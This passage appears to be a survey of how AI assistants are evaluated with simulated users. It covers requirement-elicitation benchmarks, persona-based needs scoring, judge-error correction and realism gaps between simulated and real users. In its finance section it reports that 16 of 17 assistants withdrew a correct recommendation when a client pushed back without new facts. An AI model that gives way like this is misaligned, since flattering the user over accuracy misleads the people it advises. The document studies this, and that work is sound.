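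When Jin and colleagues ran the same short prompt in ReqElicitGym, its recall was only 0.39. The two studies measured recall against different lists of requirements, so the results don't show that people are nearly twice as forthcoming as simulated users. Korn and colleagues' lists cover the whole system, including its main functions. In ReqElicitGym, the opening request already states the main functions, and only the missing details count towards recall.

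Still, the students were free to say more than the question required. When the chatbot asked about staff numbers and access rights at the ski resorts, one student added that staff should be able to check the stock at other locations. A simulated user with a strict disclosure rule might have withheld that until asked about it.

### Experts, vague users and people who change their minds

ReqElicitGym has only one kind of user, who gives a straight answer to any question about a requirement on the list. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how much that matters. Its benchmark has 341 projects, which are games, small apps and websites. It has as many websites as ReqElicitGym, taken from the same source. A language model wrote a detailed requirements document for each project from its description, tests and other material, and two of the researchers checked it. On average,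 a document contains 193 separate requirements, while the opening request is only 13 tokens long.

Like the users in UserSWE, the personas come from real coding sessions. The source is SWE-chat, a large collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents, which sorts its users into types. Chen and colleagues used three that together cover about 80% of the collection:

- The **expert nitpicker** gives accurate, detailed answers and has stable goals.
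- The **vague requester** speaks in broad terms and leaves many details open.
- The **mind changer** revises the requirements as the conversation goes on.

The remaining fifth of the collection has no counterpart in the test. The developers in SWE-chat were also working on code with an agent, so they may behave differently in an interview before any code exists.

To check that the personas were distinct, two people read 180 complete conversations, one with each of the three personas for each of 60 projects. They labelled each conversation as one of the personas or "other", without knowing which persona had produced it. They were right 95.8% of the time on average and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.892). This is good evidence of persona adherence but not of fidelity, because nobody compared these conversations with real ones, and a caricature of a vague user would be even easier to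 recognise.

Persona had a large effect on what the assistants learned:

| Average across six models | Expert nitpicker | Vague requester | Mind changer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that clarified at least one requirement | 44.8% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| Requirements clarified per question | 2.38 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Match between the assistant's final document and the reference | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

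The last row is the average score per requirement, where a requirement scores 1 if the assistant's document covers it, 0 if the document omits it and −1 if the document violates it. All three users had the same requirements, but the average question to the vague requester revealed less than a quarter as much as one to the expert. How much an assistant learns per question from a cooperative user is therefore a poor guide to how much it would learn from a vague one.

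The models also differed in how they responded to vagueness. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague requester. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with everybody.

Clarifying more requirements per question didn't guarantee a better final document. Gemini clarified the most, 1.70 on average, but its documents scored only 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol clarified the fewest, 0.65, and its documents scored highest, at 0.73. Its habit of continuing to question vague users lowers its average, but that can't fully explain why its documents were better. Even at Gemini's rate with expert users, 3.5 requirements per question, covering all 193 requirements would take about 55 questions. Much of any good document must therefore be sensible guesses, so the final score measures guessing as well as elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored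 highest when the models wrote their documents without asking any questions.

Asking questions still helped every model. The average document score rose from 0.21 without a conversation to 0.49 with one. The score for websites that a coding agent built from GPT-5.6 Sol's documents rose from 0.38 to 0.66.

### When users don't yet know what they want

A fixed list assumes that the user already has every requirement in mind and only needs to be asked the right question. That is reasonable for a peanut allergy, but less so for the look of a website or the tone of an essay. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiscoverLLM* that people often form such wishes by seeing possible results. Someone who asks for an essay in "a unique tone" may be unable to say which tone. They might reject one draft as too emotional and the next as too distant before they realise they want something restrained but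 personal. Similarly, when the chatbot in Korn and colleagues' study asked one student how a customer would make a booking, the student wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot proposed a sequence of steps.

The mind changer persona addresses only part of this objection. It tests whether an assistant notices a revision, drops the old requirement and keeps the rest, which any assistant needs to do with real users. But the simulated user has the complete requirements document from the start, and the assistant's final document has to match it whichever persona the assistant talked to. The mind changer can therefore change its requirements during the conversation, but it can't end up with one that wasn't in the original document.

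Reversals may also be a poor model of discovery. Kim and colleagues examined 75 conversations in which people wrote a story, poem or essay with an assistant, and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. People mostly made their wishes more specific instead of replacing them. These were short writing tasks, though, and people may change their minds more often over a long software project.

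In AcCoRD, the simulated user reveals some preferences only when the assistant shows it something relevant. For example, a shopper might not think of carbon-fibre plates until the assistant mentions a running shoe that has them. If the assistant asks a general question about preferences, the user gives a neutral answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, scored 0.80 on ordinary hidden preferences in the shopping test but only 0.23 on these triggered ones. The shopping test has only about 35 triggered preferences, but the travel test has about 175 and shows a gap in the same direction, with scores of 0.88 for ordinary preferences and 0.65 for triggered ones.

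Kim and colleagues' simulated user starts with broad wishes, such as "includes an animal", that branch into more specific ones, such as a pet and then a cat. The user can't ask for a cat until the assistant has suggested one or produced a draft that fits. Asking more questions can make an assistant do worse in this setup. When the researchers told a small Llama model to help users discover what they wanted, it mainly asked questions the users couldn't answer, and its discovery score in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A small Qwen model given the same instruction offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

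ReqElicitGym can't reward the second approach, such as showing the user two page designs, because its assistants can only ask a question or stop. This matters most for style. Real people may need to see a design before they know whether they like it, so a test based on questions alone may be the wrong way to measure how well an assistant uncovers style preferences.

Even when simulated users discover what they want during the conversation, those discoveries are written in advance. Kim and colleagues build the branching wishes from finished stories, articles and drawings, and acknowledge that an assistant can only uncover what the user is already disposed to want. In a real interview, the assistant may also create a wish. About 15% of the questions produced with Korn and colleagues' short prompt introduced new ideas, such as a loyalty programme for the salon, and the researchers noticed that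 these suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. A salon owner who says yes to the programme may have discovered a real need or may just be agreeing to a pleasant suggestion. Scoring against a fixed list gives the assistant no credit for the programme in either case.

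## Turning user needs into test criteria and scores

An assistant can uncover every requirement on a list and still serve the user badly. Suppose it learns about the peanut allergy and the thirty-minute limit, then suggests seven recipes that meet both requirements. A parent who rarely cooks still can't use them if they are full of words like "deglaze" and "julienne". To catch this, a developer needs criteria for how the assistant helps a particular user as well as for what it produces.

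### From a trait to a criterion

To turn a user description such as "unfamiliar with medical terms" into a test criterion, the developer has to work out what such a person needs, and then what a judge would see in the transcript if the assistant provided it. PersonaChatBench, published by Deng and colleagues in October 2026, does this. In its health conversations, the assistant plays a doctor, and some of the simulated patients know few medical terms, so they need explanations in everyday language. If a patient asks what "benign" means, the judge can check whether the assistant explains the word plainly.

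The same steps work for other traits:

| Trait | Need | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who knows few medical terms | Everyday language | The doctor explains a term in plain words when the patient asks |
| Student who wants to try each step | A hint before the solution | The tutor leaves the next step for the student |
| Customer who doubts their own memory | A check of the facts | The agent looks at the record and reports what it shows |
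| Traveller who wants control over the choice | A reason and a chance to object | The agent gives a brief reason and waits before making a final booking choice |

These criteria vary from user to user, unlike AlignMind's five model-written ones. For some of the finance personas, a fixed mapping produces the needs automatically. It turns low familiarity with finance into a need for plain language, and high sensitivity to risk into a need to hear the risks first. If a client wants answers of about 150 words, a program counts the words.

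Inferring what a user needs from a trait still involves an assumption. For example, a patient who doesn't know the word "benign" might want to learn it to look it up later. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether an assistant met written criteria, and that real people might report something different.

### When a need counts

Deng and colleagues' judge doesn't score a need until the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond, because an assistant can't be expected to know about a preference the user hasn't expressed. If unexpressed preferences counted, an assistant could gain points by guessing from stereotypes, for example by simplifying every answer to an older patient. If a patient asks for plainer language and then leaves, that need isn't scored either, because there is no later reply to judge.

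Each need therefore gets one of seven statuses. Three carry credit: satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) and not satisfied (0). The other four leave the need out of the score, because it doesn't apply to the task, the user never expressed it, no reply followed, or the evidence is too thin. If $N$ is the set of scored needs and $c_n$ is the credit for need $n$, the score for a conversation is

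$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} c_n.$$

Suppose a patient asks a doctor for plain language and gets it, then asks the doctor to check that they have understood and gets only a partial check. The first need scores 1 and the second scores 0.5. A third need never comes up, so it is left out of the average, and the overall score is $100 \times (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75$. The judge should quote both the request and the reply as evidence. A thank-you from the user doesn't count as evidence, and an assistant gets no credit for pleasing the user by breaking a policy or getting the facts wrong.

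This rule is fair to the assistant in each conversation, but it makes averages harder to compare. In the coding domain, only 5,128 of 12,000 planned conversations with a persona have a needs score, partly because some judgments are missing. GPT-6 Astra's coding score of 96.49 comes from 24 conversations, while the scores for the two Gemini models each come from all 600. One travel persona, the "concise planner", expressed only 8.6% of its needs, so its conversations tested very little of what it needed.

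### Six domains and twenty assistants

PersonaChatBench has 806 tasks, and each assistant should have about 6,400 conversations. Every task has several personas and a neutral user, who knows the same facts but has no persona. Mathematics is the only domain without a shared opening exchange, because the students write their own openings.

| Domain | Tasks | Personas per task | What the task score measures | Gap between best and worst type of user |
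|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 200 | 5 | Share of the expected enquiries the doctor covers | 7.02 |
| Coding | 100 | 6 | Whether the final program passes every test | 8.14 |
| Mathematics | 205 | 6 | Whether the solution is correct and properly argued | 1.57 |
| Finance | 97 | 11 | Share of points on an expert rubric | 3.09 |
| Customer service | 132 | 8 | Whether the agent follows the policy to the end | 8.98 |
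| Travel | 72 | 5 | Quality of the options the agent records | Left out |

The gaps in the last column are in points out of 100, averaged over the 20 assistants. They include the neutral user but not the five finance personas that change from question to question. The overall task average excludes travel because its original scoring gives no points when no choice is recorded, even if the traveller asked for more time.

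The ranking depends on whether the score measures the task or the user's needs:

| Assistant | Task performance, five domains | Needs satisfied, six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.53 | 86.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.57 | 84.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.66 | 91.27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.58 | 89.05 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 56.05 | 71.63 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.23 | 72.69 |

These are the top three assistants on tasks, the bottom two, and GPT-6 Sol, which ranks fifteenth on tasks but second on needs.

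In a separate audit, a judge model checks the simulated user for invented facts, leaked answers, contradictions of the persona and endings that don't fit the dialogue. On average, 95.70% of conversations passed across five domains, but health has no overall pass mark.

Some personas did much worse than that average. In customer service, the auditor rejected 14.4% of conversations with a customer who bundles several questions together, compared with 0.5% for the neutral customer. In finance, it rejected 21.9% of conversations with a "careful learner" who is new to the subject. Most of these rejections concerned only the shared opening question, which often used expert language that a beginner wouldn't use. Removing the rejected finance conversations changed no assistant's task score by more than 0.4 points.

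A persona can also pass the audit even if its traits rarely appear. In health, the auditor recorded how often each trait appeared when the conversation gave an opportunity for it. The average was 81% for the trusting, well-informed patient but only 18% for the guarded patient in a hurry. Results for the guarded patient may therefore be weak evidence about people who really are guarded.

### Where task success and satisfied needs diverge

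Assistants often finish the task without giving the user the help they asked for. Among coding conversations that ended with a working program and had a needs score, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. In one, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program and gave the right answer to a worked example, but explained one step incorrectly. The user had asked for the example to understand that kind of step.

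Similarly, mathematics tutors were better at demonstrating a method than at giving a hint and letting the student try. Needs scores for this kind of help averaged 86.6 for students who wanted a demonstration and 75.3 for those who wanted a hint, and all 20 assistants scored higher with demonstrations. The gap was the same size when every student reached a correct solution, so the task score would not have shown it.

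In customer service, the gap between task and needs scores was widest for the customer who doubts their own memory, who had the highest average task score (78.71) and the lowest needs score (37.13). Agents tended to accept the customer's self-correction and carry on without checking the record. In a closer analysis, 14 assistants met this customer's need in 85.7% of scored conversations where the policy already required checking a misremembered fact, and in 25.7% of the others.

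An assistant can also respond well to requests but do the task badly. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.54 on patients' needs but covered only 41.00% of the expected enquiries. A patient who doesn't mention an old injury is unlikely to request that the doctor ask about it.

In finance, meeting a need sometimes made the advice worse. One client, offering no new facts, challenged GPT-6 Astra's recommendation of a put option, a contract that protects against falling prices. Astra withdrew the recommendation, and its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full credit for all three of the client's needs. Of the 17 assistants that had first given the experts' preferred answer, 16 withdrew it. The client wanted reasons and an honest account of uncertainty, and an assistant can satisfy both by retreating to "it depends". Optimising an assistant for the needs score alone might teach it to give in to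 such challenges.

### Average, worst persona and spread

Suppose a developer tests an assistant with $K$ personas, and let $s_k$ be its score with persona $k$. Three summaries are useful:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad \text{worst} = \min_k s_k, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_k s_k - \min_k s_k.$$

Suppose two assistants each plan dinners in 20 conversations with each of four personas, and the score is the percentage of conversations they pass:

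| | Warm | Rude | Indecisive | Novice | Average | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 85 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| Assistant B | 95 | 90 | 85 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 45 |

Assistants A and B have the same average score, but B fails half of its novice users. A developer whose users are mostly novices should choose A. Developers should read the spread alongside the other two figures, because an assistant that fails every user has a spread of zero.

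Chance alone also produces a spread. If an assistant's true pass rate is 80% with every persona, a score based on 20 conversations has a standard error of about 9 points, and the expected spread between the best and worst of four such scores is about 18 points. A's spread of 10 is therefore not evidence that persona matters, while B's spread of 45 would be very hard to explain by chance. With 200 conversations per persona, the expected spread from chance falls to about 6 points.

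To see how much of a gap between personas is due to chance, the developer runs the same task with the same persona several times and checks whether scores differ more between personas than between runs. Deng and colleagues did this when choosing their finance questions. They started with 361 questions and two assistants, and found 176 on which scores for the best and worst types of client were far apart. Only 99 of these met their test for a repeated difference in two further rounds. Some of the other 77 may have had real but smaller effects. Still, a developer who stopped after one round would have attributed all 176 gaps to the persona.

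On a typical question in the final set, scores for the best and worst types of client differed by 22 to 24 points, depending on the assistant, while repeated runs with the same client differed by about 5 points. The set was deliberately weighted towards questions on which the client matters, so it overstates how much persona would matter for finance questions in general.

Most of the main results come from one conversation per task and persona. In customer service, the margin of error for one assistant's score with one persona is about 6 points either way. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.70% of cases with the self-doubting customer and 71.97% with the customer who wants reasons. That gap is well beyond the margin, but the researchers singled it out because it was the largest in the domain, so a repeat would probably show a smaller one. Similarly, the worst persona's score is often partly bad luck,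 because it is the lowest of several. To reduce this bias, a developer can identify the worst persona in one set of runs and measure it again in another.

A pattern across many assistants is more convincing, especially if the transcripts explain it. Customers who give up early lowered completion by an average of 7.2 points across 14 assistants. Almost all of this drop came from cases where the agent must refuse a request, take a callback number and notify a manager. The customer says "never mind" after the refusal and leaves before the agent can finish. Customers who want reasons lowered completion by 7.5 points. They ask why the problem happened after the agent has approved their request, and the agent often passes the finished case to a manager unnecessarily. A developer could fix this second fault by changing the agent's instructions. The first is partly caused by the user, although the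 agent could ask for the number sooner.

Tasks that share a persona aren't independent evidence. Huang and colleagues therefore resample whole personas when they estimate margins of error, so that a thousand tasks with the same few personas don't look more conclusive than they are.

### When the persona rewrites the request

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents that use a web browser to find information or do things such as booking a stay. Each of the 74 tasks had five versions. One was the original instruction, and in the other four a simulated user asked for the task in the words of a domain expert, an older adult, a young adult or a practical user with a deadline. The simulated user had the original instruction and could answer questions about it, but the agent saw only the conversation.

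Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the personas, a drop of 36%. Each model's score fell by 28% to 45%. Completion was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults' requests, at 0.402.

The score still measures whether the agent followed the original instruction, even when the user has asked for something else, so it doesn't show that agents serve people 36% worse than they follow instructions. For example, one older user wants a fixed price before the agent sends a job offer. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped, as this user wanted, but failed the task because it hadn't sent the offer.

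Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which a persona's request scored lower than the original request. In 11.2% of these cases, the agent stopped because the user asked it to, and in 17.1% it missed only requirements that the user never mentioned. Together, these 28.3% reflect a changed or incomplete request. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. The percentages count cases and are not weighted by points lost.

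The study also lacks the neutral user that Deng and colleagues include. It compares a complete instruction with a persona's paraphrase, so some of the drop might occur with any paraphrase. A neutral user who rewrote the same instruction would help separate the effect of the persona from the effect of paraphrasing.

Simulated users caused some failures by making up answers to the agent's questions. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. With the original instruction, the agent passed without asking. Asking questions doesn't help much when the answers are made up. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion on persona requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

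The simulated users also rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 5. When a task was fully completed, they gave the top rating to 84.1% of the original requests and 62.7% of the persona requests. These ratings are noisy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also stopped before sending the older user's job offer, but that user gave MiniMax 5 out of 5 and DeepSeek 2.

### Which results survive judge errors

A judge model can fail a good conversation or pass a bad one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a score. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the share of good conversations that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad ones that it fails. The expected pass rate according to the judge is

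$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

In their example, the judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, so the measured pass rate is $p = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the true rate. A true rate of 50% is measured as 60%, and 90% as 84%. If the judge makes these errors equally often with two assistants, the better one still scores higher on average, but a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.

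The ranking of two assistants can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose assistant A should pass 80% of its conversations and B should pass 75%. With the error rates above, A appears to pass 78%. If the judge is more lenient with B, wrongly failing 5% of its good conversations and passing 40% of its bad ones, B appears to pass 81%.

A judge model's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark two small models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, the models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, but one judge's raw scores favored the weaker model by 4.6 points. In biology, that judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, so correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favor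 of the weaker model.

Results that a program can check don't depend on a judge's opinion. In customer service, fixed rules determine whether the agent completed the case, so the effect of customers who give up early was measured without a judge. The same applies to part of the drop that Li and colleagues found. In their 14 professional tasks, a program checks the final state of the website, and average completion fell from 0.79 to between 0.36 and 0.45, depending on the persona. Both results still depend on how the simulated users behaved.

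A judge that favours one assistant is also unlikely to explain a pattern that appears with every assistant. In health, all 20 assistants covered more of the expected enquiries with the trusting, well-informed patient than with the private patient in a hurry, by an average of 7.08 points. But a judge that was harsher on conversations with the private patient could produce the same gap for all 20. To rule that out, people would have to check the judge's decisions separately for each persona.

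It is much less certain that OpenAI's models are best at meeting users' needs. They take six of the top seven places on needs, but an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, played most of the users and did most of the judging. In finance, OpenAI's models also had the shortest conversations, and shorter conversations went with higher needs scores. Deng and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of conversation length from favouritism. On tasks, the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is less than a point, which is too small to read much into.

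Li and colleagues had two people check their judge on 22 tasks. They agreed with the judge on whether the agent had met a requirement in 86% and 88% of cases. Agreement beyond chance was weaker on whether the user had raised the requirement (kappa of 0.47 and 0.20), so the overall drop in completion is more reliable than the breakdown of its causes. The satisfaction ratings are even less reliable, because each person gave the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time.

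Errors by the simulated user can also look like differences between assistants. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), one simulated user completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, which reminded the simulated user what it had already tried. Having the simulated user track its own history cut the standard deviation across five reply styles from 12.4 points to 2.0.

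A developer can correct judge errors by having people label a sample of conversations and solving the formula above for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The correction is least reliable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports margins so wide after this correction that they were almost useless, although other methods gave narrower ones. Without any correction, the margins for some combinations of judge and assistant missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

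Estimating pass rates also takes many labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating one to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers. At that rate, checking two assistants with four personas each would take about 1,600 labels.

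## How simulated users differ from real ones in conversation

A real parent might open a chat with "week of dinners, 2 kids, nothing weird". A language model playing the same parent might write, "Hi! I'm a busy parent of two looking for a week of healthy, family-friendly dinners. My son has a peanut allergy, and I only have thirty minutes to cook on weekdays. Could you help me put together a plan? Thank you so much!" Both examples are invented, but the contrast is typical. The simulated message is longer, tidier and friendlier, and it includes the allergy and the time limit before the assistant has asked about them.

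Some real parents write like that too, so the message alone is not evidence of a problem. The problem arises when almost every parent in a test writes that way. Researchers therefore compare how often each kind of behaviour occurs across whole sets of real and simulated conversations, which is called a distribution-level comparison.

### Comparing two sets of conversations

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 1,000 real conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. In each one, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The tasks cover 16 domains, including computer hardware, nutrition, songwriting and job applications. A model summarised each task in under 20 words, and seven simulated users then attempted it with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. Six came from prompting three general models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma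 3) to play either "a human user" or a persona written for the task. The seventh was UserLM, a model trained on real chats to write the user's messages.

The researchers compared the conversations on eight dimensions, in three groups:

- **What the user is doing:** the intent behind each message, and feedback to the assistant.
- **What the user brings:** emotion, personal facts (which the researchers call identity) and knowledge of the subject.
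- **How the user writes:** length, language (readability and range of vocabulary) and errors.

In an earlier study, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, had 146 people hold 2,124 conversations about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of learning. Simulated users with 85 different profiles held another 1,856. The conditions weren't quite the same, because the people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users only to GPT models. Still, some of the differences are far too large for that to be a likely explanation. Here is the feedback users gave the assistant:

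| Feedback in the conversation | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.66% | 0.32% |
| Positive only | 25.05% | 99.62% |
| Negative only | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| Both | 1.32% | 0.05% |

Total variation distance, which Liu and colleagues use for several of their dimensions, turns such a table into one number. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the percentages of real and simulated conversations in category $k$, then

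$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \frac{71.34 + 74.57 + 1.98 + 1.27}{2} \approx 74.6.$$

A distance of 0 means the two sets have the same mix, and 100 means they share no category. Here, about three quarters of the simulated conversations would have to move to another row to match the real ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, the distance for feedback was 6.7 for UserLM, about 27 for GPT-5.2 and 45 for GPT-4o mini.

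### Length, polish and pacing

Simulated users often write more than real ones. In Wang and colleagues' study, they averaged 178 tokens per turn, compared with 37 for people, but took slightly fewer turns (3.8 compared with 4.4). In Liu and colleagues' study, real users wrote 150 words per conversation, models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102, and UserLM wrote only 90.

Simulated users' longer messages can change what an assistant does. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. The simulated users' queries almost never retrieved the passages that a real user's query retrieved.

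Polished writing also gives simulated users away. *TRACER* (2026) examines why simulated customers fail to pass as human in customer-service chats. For models from the Gemini and Doubao families, the absence of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences was a reason in 93.8 to 98.8% of cases. Mentioning typos in the prompt can help. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to play "a human user" and noted that people make typos, its error rate was 9.91, close to the real users' 9.17. But it wrote more than four times as many words as they did.

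People also tend to give information a little at a time. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 read real conversations without the user's last message and tried to reconstruct it. A judge model scored how much the messages resembled a user's writing, giving the real ones an average of 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The largest gap was in information pacing. Wang and colleagues found that simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people more often built one step by step. An assistant that never asks questions will therefore do better with simulated users, unless a disclosure rule makes them hold information back.

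### Knowledge and disagreement

Simulated users can show too much knowledge of a subject while lacking details about their own situation. One real user in Liu and colleagues' data described a diabetic patient with a fever and a five-day cough, and asked what a blood-gas test would show. The scenario given to UserLM mentioned only a user who wanted to analyse a patient's case and get a diagnosis, and UserLM made up a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. The scenario left out the details that made the real question specific, so the mismatch isn't entirely due to UserLM.

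In most of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, real users asked more specific questions than simulated ones. The exception was learning a new skill, probably because real beginners didn't know enough to ask specific questions.

Knowledge also affects how users react when an assistant disagrees with them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, collected real conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Simulated users then wrote their own version of the user's next message. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, simulating the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

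Luna reacted more than real users did to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief, Luna disputed it 16.2% of the time if a judge model considered the belief correct and 58.1% of the time if it considered the belief incorrect. For real users, the rates were 7.2% and 12.2%. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The user then repeated the argument, whereas Luna explained what was wrong with it, even though Luna was supposed to hold that belief.

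Part of this result depends on what counts as pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by claiming the assistant had misunderstood, with phrases like "I meant". If all such replies count, Luna reacts to disagreement about as strongly as people do, but it still tends to check facts. Other models behaved differently, and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement much as people did but pushed back about twice as often, after 43.4% of challenges. A developer therefore has to check both how often a simulated user objects and what makes it object.

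### Manners and emotion

Wang and colleagues classified 99.84% of simulated users as polite, but only 4.71% of real users. Nearly all the real users were neutral, and hardly any were rude. Simulated users also promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.58% of conversations, while real users did so in 13.61% and usually just took the advice and moved on.

This may be compatible with Huang's finding that simulated users object too often, since a user can be both too friendly and too quick to correct a fact in the same conversation, as a helpful assistant might be. The studies also used models from different generations, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

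Simulated users can err toward either positive or negative emotion. Liu and colleagues' simulated users often expressed joy. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), models playing patients with respiratory problems reproduced the clinical content well but expressed more negative emotion than people trained to play patients. A model may exaggerate whichever emotion seems to suit the role. Real patients, though, might differ from both the models and the human role-players.

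### Realism depends on the domain

A simulated user that is realistic in one domain may be unrealistic in another. For job applications, real users in Liu and colleagues' study mostly asked the assistant to write or change text, such as a CV, while GPT-4o mini, simulating a user, tended to ask for advice on how to improve one. A developer who relied on this simulated user would mostly be testing the assistant's advice rather than its writing.

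UserLM was closer to real users on most dimensions, but unlike real applicants, it didn't mention past clients and co-workers in job applications. It also missed how emotion varies between tasks. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names.

Conversation length shows the same problem. Across the 16 domains, the average number of turns in UserLM's conversations correlated at 0.66 with the real average. For GPT-5.2 with a task-specific persona, the correlation was −0.28, so its conversations tended to be slightly shorter in the domains where people talked longer. Simulated conversations had to last between four and ten turns, which may have distorted this comparison. UserLM also had an advantage throughout, because it was trained on one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations.

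### Different people, similar conversations

People also differ in what they choose to talk about, which is hard to see in a summary of a task. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 530 participants from 52 countries. Each had conversations in four domains: anything they liked, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile with their demographic details, their own description of their values, and how they wanted an AI to behave.

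The simulated users received the same instructions as the real people but chose different topics. They tended to choose familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which discourages models from starting such discussions. GPT-4o also couldn't bring up events that happened after its training data ended.

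To measure variety, the researchers converted users' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the distance between messages from every pair of users in the same domain. Two people writing about remote work are close together, and both are far from someone writing about abortion.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, $D$, compares the two resulting sets of distances. If $F_{\text{sim}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ are the shares of simulated and real pairs that are no more than $x$ apart, then

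$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)|.$$

Suppose five simulated pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, while five real pairs have distances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At $x = 0.4$, the simulated share is four fifths and the real share is zero. No other value of $x$ gives a larger gap, so $D = 0.8$.

In *PRISM-X*, $D$ was above 0.90 in every domain, so there was a distance within which more than 90% of simulated pairs fell but fewer than 10% of real pairs did. The simulated users were much more alike than real ones, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing, the domain in which real people varied most. But $D$ measures how little the two sets of distances overlap, not how far apart they are. If every simulated pair had a distance of 0.80 and every real pair 0.81, $D$ would be 1 despite the tiny difference.

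The assistant also responded differently to real and simulated users. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant tended to be more flattering in its next reply. With simulated users, who flattered the assistant far more from their second message onwards, it tended to become slightly less flattering. An unrealistic user can therefore change the behaviour that the developer is trying to observe. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation as relatively simple, so newer simulated users may do better.

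### Why many personas don't make a population

A persona describes only part of a person, and the model has to fill in the rest. If it does so in much the same way each time, people who should differ end up alike. Suppose half of an assistant's users are warm and half are rude, and the lengths of their messages in words are as follows:

| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 10, 30, 50 | 30, 30, 30 |
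| Rude | 2, 10, 18 | 10, 10, 10 |

The simulated users have the right average for each persona. But variation in a population has two parts, the variation within each persona and the variation between them:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within personas} + \text{variance between persona averages}.$$

The variance is $154.7 + 100 = 254.7$ for the real users and $0 + 100 = 100$ for the simulated users, which is 39% of the real variance. Adding a thousand more warm and rude simulated users of the same kind wouldn't change that, and the test would still have no warm user who writes only ten words.

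More detailed personas help only if the model uses the details. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models fill in a personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans by drawing a small region around each real person's answers and counting how many regions contained at least one simulated person. The best model covered 80% of the regions and the worst covered 6%. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 made little difference.

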